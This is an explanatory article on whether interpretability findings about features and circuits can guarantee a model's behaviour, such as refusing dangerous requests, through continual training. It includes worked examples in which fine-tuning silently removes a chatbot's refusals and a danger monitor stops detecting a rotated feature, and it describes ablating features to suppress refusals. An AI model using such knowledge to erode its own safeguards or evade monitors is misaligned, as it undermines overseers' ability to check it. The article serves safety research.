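# Can mechanistic interpretability findings support guarantees about behaviour in continual learning?

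## What would it mean to guarantee a behaviour while a model keeps learning?

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or datasets, usually with little or no access to the earlier data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal patterns and computations that produce its outputs. Suppose they find a pattern inside a chatbot and show that its refusals of dangerous requests depend on that pattern. The developer then trains the chatbot on medical questions, which slightly changes many of its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how a network responds). The researchers made their finding on the old weights, so it is far from clear that it can support any guarantee about the new model.

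### Forgetting, with two tasks

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on a set of examples. Take a small network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits as odd or even. Task A consists of zeros and ones, task B of twos and threes. The developer trains on A until the network does well, then trains on B and shows it no more zeros or ones. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

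| | Accuracy on A | Loss on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 98% | 0.06 | 52% |
| After training on B | 71% | 0.90 | 97% |

Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. In the later stage, those examples were all twos and threes, so nothing stopped training from changing the weights the model needed for zeros and ones.

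Forgetting is the loss on the old task after the update minus the loss before it. Write $\theta_A$ for the weights at the end of task A, $\theta_B$ for the weights at the end of task B, and $L_A$ for the loss on task A. Then

$$F_A = L_A(\theta_B) - L_A(\theta_A) = 0.90 - 0.06 = 0.84.$$

A negative value would mean that training on twos and threes had improved the network's performance on zeros and ones, which sometimes happens when tasks have something in common.

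A model can forget a good deal, measured by loss, before any of its answers change. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. If the model gives the right answer for an image a probability of 0.99, that image adds about 0.01 to the total loss. If the probability falls to 0.60, the image adds 0.51, but the model still classifies it correctly. A low enough average loss does limit the error rate. With two possible answers, each wrong one adds at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.06 means an error rate of at most about 9%. An average loss of 0.90 is too high to set any limit.

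For longer sequences most researchers count accuracy, using definitions from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They test the model on every task after each stage of training and write $R_{i,j}$ for its accuracy on task $j$ once it has finished task $i$. With $T$ tasks in all,

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}, \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

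ACC is average accuracy at the end of the sequence. BWT, or backward transfer, is the average change in accuracy on each earlier task since the model finished learning it. In the digit example, ACC is 84% and BWT is minus 27 percentage points. Large negative backward transfer is called catastrophic forgetting.

In one experiment, they trained a small network on 20 tasks in a row, with 1,000 examples per task. Each task used handwritten digits rotated by a different fixed angle. With one pass over each task's data and no protection against forgetting, average accuracy ended at 0.53 and backward transfer at −0.08. With five passes, average accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. With the extra passes, the network learned each task better at first (accuracy just after learning was roughly 0.83, against 0.61) but then forgot more of it. The same network reached 0.89 when it was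 trained on all the tasks shuffled together, so the lower accuracy came from the order of the data rather than a lack of capacity.

Forgetting can be measured in different ways, and a bound on one measure doesn't necessarily bound another. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in large language models, gives a forgetting rate that compares a model's later score on a task with its best earlier score, whereas backward transfer compares the later score with the score just after the model learned the task. If accuracy is 90% just after learning, rises to 95% and then falls to 88%, the loss is two points by backward transfer and seven by the forgetting rate.

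### Features, superposition and readouts

All of these numbers describe a network from the outside. Interpretability researchers look at what happens in between. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A feature is a pattern in the input that a layer represents, such as a curved line, the past tense or the colour yellow. The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the activation space. In the notation of Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, the activation for an input $x$ is a weighted sum,

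$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

where the vector $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the number $f_i(x)$ says how strongly the pattern is present in $x$.

The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered requiring that people can understand the pattern, but that would exclude anything a network discovers that people don't yet understand. They settled loosely on properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. This is a weak basis for a proof, because a theorem about preserving a feature needs to specify which function it is about.

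A layer can also hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

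Superposition causes interference between features. In a regular pentagon with arms of length one, switching on a single feature at full strength also gives a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along each of the two far ones. The network has to filter out these false readings or tolerate them, which it can do because rare features seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents superposition as a tradeoff in which the network accepts a little interference in order to represent many more features. This tradeoff is much better in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions than in a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

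A feature affects the model's output only through later computation that extracts its value from the activations, called the readout. Masip and colleagues model the readout as a vector $r_i$ for which $r_i^\top a(x) \approx f_i(x)$. Substituting the weighted sum for $a(x)$ shows that an exact readout needs $r_i^\top \phi_i = 1$ and $r_i^\top \phi_j = 0$ for every other feature $j$. When there are more features than dimensions, the readouts cannot all satisfy these conditions, so some will pick up noise from other features.

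*Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines a circuit as a group of features that interact to produce a specific behaviour. Researchers also describe circuits made of a network's own parts, such as attention heads, which move information between words. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a group of attention heads that together work out the indirect object of a clause. Given "Ann and Tom met, and Tom handed the keys to", such a circuit leads the model to continue with "Ann".

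Nobody hands researchers the list of features in a real model. To get one they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad a \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

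Here $g$ is a simple function that typically sets negative values to zero. Researchers treat each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as the direction of one feature and the matching entry of $f$ as that feature's strength. The reconstruction error is the difference between the rebuilt activation and the real one.

The method rests on the hypothesis that every activation vector has one correct sparse decomposition. But Masip and colleagues warn that two SAEs trained from different random starting values can learn different features, and Hu and colleagues conclude that SAE features do not form a unique decomposition of a model's activity. "The refusal feature" may therefore partly reflect the SAE that found it.

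### What a guarantee has to specify

A behavioural guarantee is a proved bound on how badly a model can do. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give a definition precise enough to take apart. A set $T$ of weight settings is safe at level $\delta$ if

$$\text{for every } \theta' \in T: \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta.$$

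In words, whichever permitted weights $\theta'$ the model ends up with, its average score on the measure $\phi$, over inputs $x$ and right answers $y$ from the distribution $P$, is no worse than $\delta$. (This $\phi$ is a penalty, where low is good, and has nothing to do with the feature directions above.)

Guaranteeing a behaviour starts with choosing how to measure it. For digit classification, the measure can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Refusal of dangerous requests is harder to measure, because someone has to give a written response a numerical score, often by using another model as the judge. A proof then applies to the judge's decisions, even when they are wrong.

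A guarantee also has to specify which inputs it covers. A guarantee over 500 listed prompts does not extend to reworded versions of them. A guarantee over a distribution covers prompts nobody has written yet, but only on average. A failure rate of 0.1% still allows about a thousand failures in a million requests, and an attacker will look for them. A guarantee over all inputs would hold against the attacker too, but it is by far the hardest to prove, because a single input that causes a failure makes it false.

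The set of permitted weights, $T$, limits how much the model can learn under the guarantee. If $T$ contains only the current weights, the guarantee is easy to meet because the model cannot change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that leaving the model unchanged always satisfies their definition, as long as the model was good enough to begin with. A larger $T$ gives later training more freedom but makes the bound harder to prove. The definition doesn't require good performance on the new task, so a model could satisfy it while learning almost nothing.

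A guarantee over a distribution usually also carries a probability of failure, because nobody can test on the whole distribution. The developer measures the average on a sample of $N$ examples and allows for bad luck in the draw. For a measure that lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far a sample average can stray from the true one, gives a sufficient condition:

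$$\text{measured average} \;\le\; \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that the sample misleads. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence from 1,000 examples, the measured error must be 6.1% or lower. With 10,000 examples 8.8% will do, and with ten examples no result is good enough. The examples must be independent draws from the distribution in question, and the developer must not have used them to choose the weights. For a whole set of permitted weights, the same calculation works if one fixes the set before drawing the sample and then averages, example by example, the worst result that any permitted setting could give.

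### Before the update, after it, or on a benchmark

An advance guarantee is proved before an update and covers every update in the permitted set. For the digit network, it might state that the network will still classify at least 90% of zeros and ones correctly after training on any new pictures, provided no weight moves by more than 0.01. The guarantee must hold even if an adversary chooses the new training data. A few research groups have computed certified regions of weights that support guarantees of this form.

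An after-the-fact certificate covers only the set of weights that training has produced. If the network from the table got 71% on 1,000 fresh zeros and ones, the developer could certify at least 67% with 95% confidence. Such a certificate is much easier to obtain than a guarantee given before training, and it doesn't restrict how the model is trained. But the developer may pay for an update and then find that it is unusable, and each further update needs a new certificate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that full re-testing is often impractical because of cost, delay or lost access to the old data. They also cite US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that allow planned model updates only if the developer can demonstrate beforehand that the updates are safe.

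A benchmark score measures performance on a fixed set of examples. It becomes a statistical certificate only when those examples are a fair sample of the inputs that matter and were not used in training or in choosing between models. Popular public tests rarely meet these conditions. An average score can also stay the same while individual answers change. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after an update may have lost 100 correct answers and gained 100 others. If the lost answers are refusals, gains on other questions do not make up for them. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts losses and gains separately, item by item, and corrects for guessing. Without that correction, a comparison of two classifiers that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would show 25% "forgetting", although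 neither knew any of the answers.

### Models that keep changing

This question is urgent because developers keep training language models after the initial round. They train them further to follow instructions, reason and handle specialist subjects, and models in use need regular updates as their inputs shift and people find new weaknesses. The average damage is often modest. Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses in areas such as culture and general knowledge. For several kinds of training, they also found that bigger models forget less. These results are encouraging for general competence but are weaker evidence about any particular safeguard, because ordinary fine-tuning by users with no bad intentions can weaken safety behaviour unrelated to the new task.

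Developers have begun to ask for stronger evidence during training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases into its own process. A safety case must give reasons to believe that what held at the last check still holds, though it need not contain a proof.

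Interpretability seems to offer such a reason. Testing a behaviour thoroughly after every update is slow work, whereas checking that one known feature is still in place could be quick, and a training method might even hold the feature there on purpose. The step from the feature to the behaviour then carries all the weight. Hu and colleagues observe that the field still lacks a general logic for getting from interpretability results to formal claims about mechanisms, even for a model that stays the same. With $\theta$ for the weights that researchers studied and $\theta'$ for the weights after further training, the inference runs:

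1. In the model with weights $\theta$, this feature causes the behaviour.
2. Training from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ preserves the feature.
3. Therefore the behaviour survives in the model with weights $\theta'$.

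## What does an experiment establish when it shows that a feature causes a behaviour?

Evidence that a feature causes a behaviour in the model with weights $\theta$ normally comes from an intervention. Researchers run the model on an input, change the activations at one layer, let the later layers run as usual, and compare the output with that of a run without the change. The weights stay the same throughout.

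### Ablation, patching and steering

For the chatbot whose refusals seem to depend on one feature, let $\phi$ be the feature's direction and $f(x)$ its value on prompt $x$. To ablate the feature, a researcher runs the chatbot on a dangerous request up to the feature's layer and subtracts the feature's contribution, so that the activation $a(x)$ becomes $a(x) - f(x)\,\phi$. The later layers then compute a response without the feature. Some researchers set the feature's value to its average over many prompts instead of zero, because the later layers may never have received a zero there during training.

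Activation patching needs two prompts. The researcher runs the chatbot on a dangerous request $x'$ and records the feature's value. Then they run it on a harmless prompt $x$, such as a request for a bread recipe, and overwrite the feature's value at the same layer with the recorded one:

$$a(x) \;\to\; a(x) + \big(f(x') - f(x)\big)\,\phi.$$

If the chatbot now refuses to explain how to bake bread, changing the feature's value was enough to turn an answer into a refusal. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this an "interchange intervention". The inserted values are always ones that the model reaches on real inputs, but their combination with the rest of the activation may never occur naturally.

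In steering, the researcher adds a chosen amount of the feature to the activation, giving $a(x) + c\,\phi$, and observes how the output changes. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing a single SAE feature at one layer of two Gemma models switched their output to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French with up to 90% success.

All three methods produce the same kind of number. Let $m(\theta, x)$ measure the behaviour on input $x$, and let $m_I(\theta, x)$ be the same measure when the researcher applies intervention $I$ during the run. The causal effect is the average difference over a chosen set of inputs $D$:

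$$\Delta_I(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, m(\theta, x) - m_I(\theta, x) \,\big].$$

If the chatbot refuses 96% of 500 dangerous prompts normally and 11% with the feature ablated, the effect is 0.85.

The size of the effect depends on the weights, the measure, the inputs and the intervention, and changing any of them can change it a great deal. For example, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that setting the relevant SAE features to zero did little to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a language model, whereas setting them to negative values worked. Because the effect is an average, a value of 0.45 could mean that ablation nearly always stops refusals for half of the prompts and does nothing for the other half.

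*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models generate text, points out that changing SAE features cannot alter the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features don't capture. Later layers still receive that part and may use it, so the size of the error also limits what researchers can establish by changing features alone.

### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

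A feature is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the feature. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when they add the feature on an input that would not normally produce the behaviour, or when they keep the feature and remove everything else under study. An explanation is complete if it covers every part of the model that can produce the behaviour, including any that would do so only if other parts were removed.

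These properties can come apart even in a tiny model. Suppose component $A$ outputs 1 for a dangerous request and 0 otherwise. A backup component $B$ also detects danger but fills in only what $A$ has failed to supply. With $d = 1$ for a dangerous request,

$$A = d, \qquad B = \max(0,\; d - A), \qquad y = A + B,$$

and the model refuses whenever $y$ is at least 0.5. On a dangerous request, the possible ablations give:

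| Removed | $A$ | $B$ | $y$ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| $A$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuses |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |

In normal use, $A$ produces every refusal. Yet a researcher who ablates $A$ will measure zero effect and may conclude that it plays no part. $A$ is sufficient, since the model refuses with $A$ alone, but it isn't necessary, because the model still refuses without it. An explanation that mentions only $A$ is therefore incomplete. To find what it leaves out, the researcher has to remove $A$ and $B$ together.

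Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. It makes a small effect hard to interpret, because the component may be irrelevant or another part of the model may have compensated for it. Testing every combination of components would distinguish these cases, but 30 components have more than a billion subsets. Self-repair can also help a behaviour last, since a working backup can preserve it when the main component is damaged. But a researcher who has tested only $A$ can't tell whether a backup exists.

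Steering can show that a feature is sufficient to cause a behaviour, but only at the strength used. Suppose a feature's value normally lies between 0 and 5, and a researcher has to raise it to 50 to get refusals. The experiment shows that the later layers respond to an extreme input, but it is weak evidence that the feature causes refusals at its usual values.

### What a model says and what it knows

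The choice of measure also determines what a finding is about. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026), researchers suppressed one French-specific SAE feature in Google's Gemma 3 and measured how well the model could produce, understand and translate French. The model stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed intact.

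The same ablation has almost no effect on the model's comprehension of French. If the researchers had measured only how much French the model wrote, they could easily have concluded that the feature held its knowledge of the language. The study concludes that such interventions bias a model's output without changing its knowledge, and it raises the possibility that fine-tuning sometimes works in the same way. The result covers one feature for one language, so it doesn't establish how common the pattern is, but it does show that a feature can have a large causal effect on output even when ablating it causes no loss of the underlying ability. The steering results above are consistent with this, since a model that switches to Chinese on command must already have learned Chinese.

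The distinction is important for safety behaviours. Suppose ablating a feature stops a chatbot from refusing dangerous requests. The chatbot may still recognise the danger, in which case the feature concerns the decision to refuse, or it may no longer recognise the danger. Counting refusals cannot distinguish these cases, and a developer who wants to preserve the behaviour would have to protect different things in each. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) addresses a similar question about models trained to forget something, and proposes testing whether researchers can restore the supposedly deleted features in the model's internal representations.

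### Locating a fact and changing it

If a causal experiment shows where a model keeps something, one would expect that to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

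1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one word position and layer put back the activation from the clean run. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

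With $v_{(t,\ell)}$ for the clean activation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$, the tracing effect is

$$p_\theta(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy prompt},\, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p_\theta(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy prompt}).$$

They restored five neighbouring layers at a time, which gives a stronger signal than restoring one. They focused on the model's MLP layers, which process each word position separately and which earlier work had linked to factual recall. For each fact and layer, they kept the largest effect at any word position, rescaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

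Then they edited the facts, mainly with ROME, a method that makes a small calculated change to one weight matrix in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they made a separate edit at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. A score of 1 means the model became certain of the false answer.

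The tracing effect was almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. In statistical models predicting an edit's score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

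ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for the tracing effect to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or of five, on several versions of the problem. They erased facts, strengthened them, and replaced the right answer with whatever the model had output when its input was noisy. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average, which left much of it for the tracing effect to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

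The relationship between causal tracing results and editing success was clearest in a problem called Fact Forcing, which trains the model to give the correct answer even when the subject is noisy and so closely copies the set-up of causal tracing. Including the tracing effect raised the explained variance in editing success from 69.7% to 72.4% when one layer was fine-tuned, and from 63.4% to 66.6% with five layers. These improvements were statistically significant but small. Even then, someone choosing where to edit would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always pick an early-to-middle layer.

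The negative result held when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with another dataset, with a smaller model, and with a version of ablation in place of tracing. They also separately tested 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, for which localisation should be most useful, and again found almost no benefit. These tests all used short English statements of fact and models that are small by current standards. Hase and colleagues caution that results may differ for larger models and other kinds of knowledge.

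"Does Localization Inform Editing?" accepts that causal tracing shows where information travels while the model runs, but argues that this is a different question from where to change the weights. It tentatively suggests that an edit at one layer can override what several others have contributed: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is discouraging for continual learning because training also changes the weights, and it can alter a fact by changing layers far from where researchers located it.

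A small demonstration by Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, is consistent with this idea. Their software shows which words each layer of a model favours. When they gave GPT2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", a word related to South Africa first appeared at layer 39. They then used ROME to change the model's answer to "Germany", which became the leading candidate as early as layer 24. The edit succeeded, but the model reached the new answer by a different route from the original.

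Benz and colleagues also found that the location of a fact can depend on its phrasing. When they asked GPT2-XL to complete three sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", causal tracing pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. Two sentences about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. They hand-picked these few prompts and say that firm conclusions would need a deeper investigation. The results for one fact also tended to fall in the same broad region of the model. Still, they are a practical warning for anyone who wants to protect "the layer that stores the fact", because a different wording in the test set could have picked out a different layer.

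### More than one explanation can pass

It is hard to work out what a single explanation tells us, and harder still if many incompatible explanations pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this using networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained one, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They then tested every circuit, or subset of the network's neurons and connections, to see whether it could compute XOR with everything else removed. Of these circuits, 85 did so perfectly.

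They then tried to explain each circuit by reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit that fitted the neurons' activations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like one algorithm's intermediate steps under patching. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

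As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would need to show why the multiple explanations should disappear with size.

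If even one of these perfect circuits lacks a neuron, the network doesn't need that neuron to compute XOR, at least when the other parts outside that circuit are also removed. So showing that one circuit can do the computation doesn't show that the whole network depends on that circuit.

Researchers have run into the same problem outside such exhaustive searches. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid explanations that proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between explanations by qualities such as simplicity, success in predicting new observations, and being hard to adjust when the evidence goes against them. These are sensible reasons to prefer one explanation, but they do not guarantee that it is right.

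### Causal abstraction and its critics

Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to define what makes an explanation correct. Researchers propose a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables, such as "is the subject plural?". They then look for an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into those variables. To test the match, they swap a variable's value between two inputs in the algorithm, make the corresponding swap in the network, and check whether both give the same output. If the outputs always agree, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement need not show where in the network each variable is. Researchers therefore usually restrict the map so that each variable has its own separate part of the activations.

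How complicated the map may be turns out to matter enormously. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible function will do, then any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs, as with written text.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
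- At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be lined up with the layers of the network.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, such a map can recover the input from the activations and then replace them with new activations that produce the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

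Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Using flexible maps, they matched an algorithm for finding a sentence's indirect object to language models with random weights, with 100% agreement. They also found matches in two small trained models that never learned the task. When they allowed only linear maps, which pick out directions in activation space, agreement in their largest model approached 100% only after full training. So the theorem doesn't rule out the kind of claim that matters most for continual learning, that a particular direction causes a behaviour.

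*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on some of those claims. It describes features that pass causal tests although the model never uses them. Its example starts from a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to its value $n$ along a direction for grammatical number, say −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. The example then adds a neuron whose value $g$ records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". This neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect any output.

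Now suppose a search for a causal feature settles on a direction halfway between these two. Its value, and the value along the remaining direction at right angles to it, are

$$u = \frac{g + n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{g - n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A researcher takes $u$ from "The woman next to the counter" and patches it into "The man next to the counter", leaving $v$ as it was. Both subjects are singular, so nothing about number should change. But converting back to the original directions gives

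$$n_{\text{new}} = \frac{u_{\text{woman}} - v_{\text{man}}}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{0.5 + 0.5}{2} = 0.5,$$

and the model continues with "are". It looks as if gender controls whether the verb is plural. In fact the intervention copied a difference in gender into the number direction, creating a connection that the model doesn't have. Ablating the gender neuron separately would have revealed this, because nothing else in the model would have changed.

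Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing intervention tests is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be genuine.

Wu and colleagues defended causal methods in 2024, in an earlier dispute about interventions that work by activating a pathway that lies dormant in normal use. They argued that using such a pathway isn't a problem in itself, and that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and control what the model does. On this view, an explanation is a tool, and having several that work is harmless. Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. They accept that overly loose maps between a system and a computation allow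 too many claims, and they suggest asking which explanations generalise and support predictions.

The critics partly agree. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the map in their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting and say that nothing guarantees it would work on new inputs. Asking for predictions about new inputs is therefore a reasonable remedy, but those inputs need to differ enough from the examples used to fit the map. The researchers got the perfect scores for models with random weights on examples they had not used to fit the map, but these were of the same type as the ones they had used.

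The defenders' standard seems about right for someone who wants to steer or monitor a model as it is now. If turning a feature down reliably stops a behaviour on new and varied inputs, it may not matter whether the model normally uses that feature. But continual learning requires the result to generalise to new weights. In the example of the inert gender neuron, a developer could keep the neuron unchanged through further training without preserving anything the model uses.

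Even a finding that avoids all these problems has a narrow logical form. For one feature, one intervention $I$, one measure and one set of inputs $D$, it states that

$$\big|\Delta_I(\theta; D)\big| \ge \varepsilon$$

for some $\varepsilon$ above zero. This is a lower limit on how sensitive the output is to one thing, at one setting of the weights. Further training moves the weights to $\theta'$ and can change many things at once, so a guarantee would also need upper limits on the output's sensitivity to everything else that changes.

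## How can a behaviour be lost when its feature is preserved?

Suppose further training leaves a feature's direction exactly where it was. The behaviour can still disappear, and a model small enough to work out by hand shows how. Masip and colleagues study what they call a feature-reader model. Its activation is the usual weighted sum of feature directions, $a(x) = \Phi f(x)$, where the columns of the matrix $\Phi$ are the directions $\phi_i$. A single readout vector $w$ turns that activation into an output:

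$$\hat y(x) = w^\top \Phi f(x) = \sum_i \gamma_i f_i(x), \qquad \gamma_i = w^\top \phi_i.$$

The number $\gamma_i$, called the alignment, measures how strongly the output depends on feature $i$.

### Four small examples

Let feature 1 detect danger in a request and feature 2 detect medical vocabulary, with $\phi_1 = (1,0)$ and $\phi_2 = (0,1)$. The chatbot refuses whenever the output is at least 0.5. Before the update, the readout is $w = (1,0)$, so the output depends only on danger. A dangerous request with no medical words has $f = (1,0)$, so the output is 1 and the chatbot refuses. The developer then updates the chatbot by training it on medical questions.

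Training might change the readout to $(0.2, 1)$. Neither direction has moved, and the danger feature still fires at 1. But the output on the same request is now 0.2, so the chatbot complies.

The readout might instead become $(1,-1)$. Danger counts for as much as before, but medical vocabulary now counts against refusing. On a request for a lethal drug dose, with $f = (1, 0.9)$, the output falls from 1 to 0.1 and the model no longer refuses. The medical feature fired at 0.9 on this request before the update too, but the old readout gave it no weight. Dangerous requests without medical words still get an output of 1, so a test set of only those requests would show no change. The causal finding also still holds, because ablating the danger feature on the lethal-dose request lowers the output by 1 in both models, from 1 to 0 in the old one and from 0.1 to −0.9 in the new one.

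Training can also change the earlier layers, which determine when the feature fires, while leaving the directions and the readout unchanged. If the danger feature now fires at 0.3 on the original request, the output is 0.3 and the chatbot complies. Comparing the feature's values on old requests before and after training would reveal this change, which a check of the direction alone would miss.

Finally, suppose training rotates the feature directions and $w$ together by 90 degrees, so that $\phi_1 = (0,1)$, $\phi_2 = (-1,0)$ and $w = (0,1)$. A monitor that measures danger along the old direction now reads 0 on the original request, but the output is still 1. The rotation leaves the output unchanged for every input, because $(Rw)^\top (R\Phi) = w^\top \Phi$ for any rotation matrix $R$.

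Preserving the direction is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for preserving the behaviour. In this model, preserving every $\gamma_i$ and every $f_i(x)$ would be sufficient, but a useful bound for real networks must allow for small changes in both.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) splits the change in a layer's output into a part due to new weights and a part due to new inputs. With primes for values after training, the version for a single readout is

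$$\hat y' - \hat y = \underbrace{(w' - w)^\top a}_{\text{readout changed}} + \underbrace{w'^\top (a' - a)}_{\text{activation changed}}.$$

Applied to the four examples, each of which starts from an output of 1, it gives:

| What training did | New readout | Activation, old → new | New output | Due to readout | Due to activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened the readout of danger | (0.2, 1) | (1, 0) → (1, 0) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
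| Made medical words count against refusal | (1, −1) | (1, 0.9) → (1, 0.9) | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Made the danger feature fire weakly | (1, 0) | (1, 0) → (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Rotated features and readout together | (0, 1) | (1, 0) → (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Freezing a layer's weights removes only the part of the drift due to the readout. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* points out that a change in any earlier layer still alters the frozen layer's inputs, and so its output. One method it examines writes new knowledge into a lookup table near the start of the network and changes no other weights, so all the drift in later layers comes from their inputs. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, considers the reverse situation, in which training cannot change the features. Forgetting then equals the interference that learning the new task causes on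 the old one, so a network can forget even when all its features are frozen.

### Allocated capacity

For features in superposition, Masip and colleagues measure how exclusively a layer encodes each one by its allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^\top \phi_j)^2}.$$

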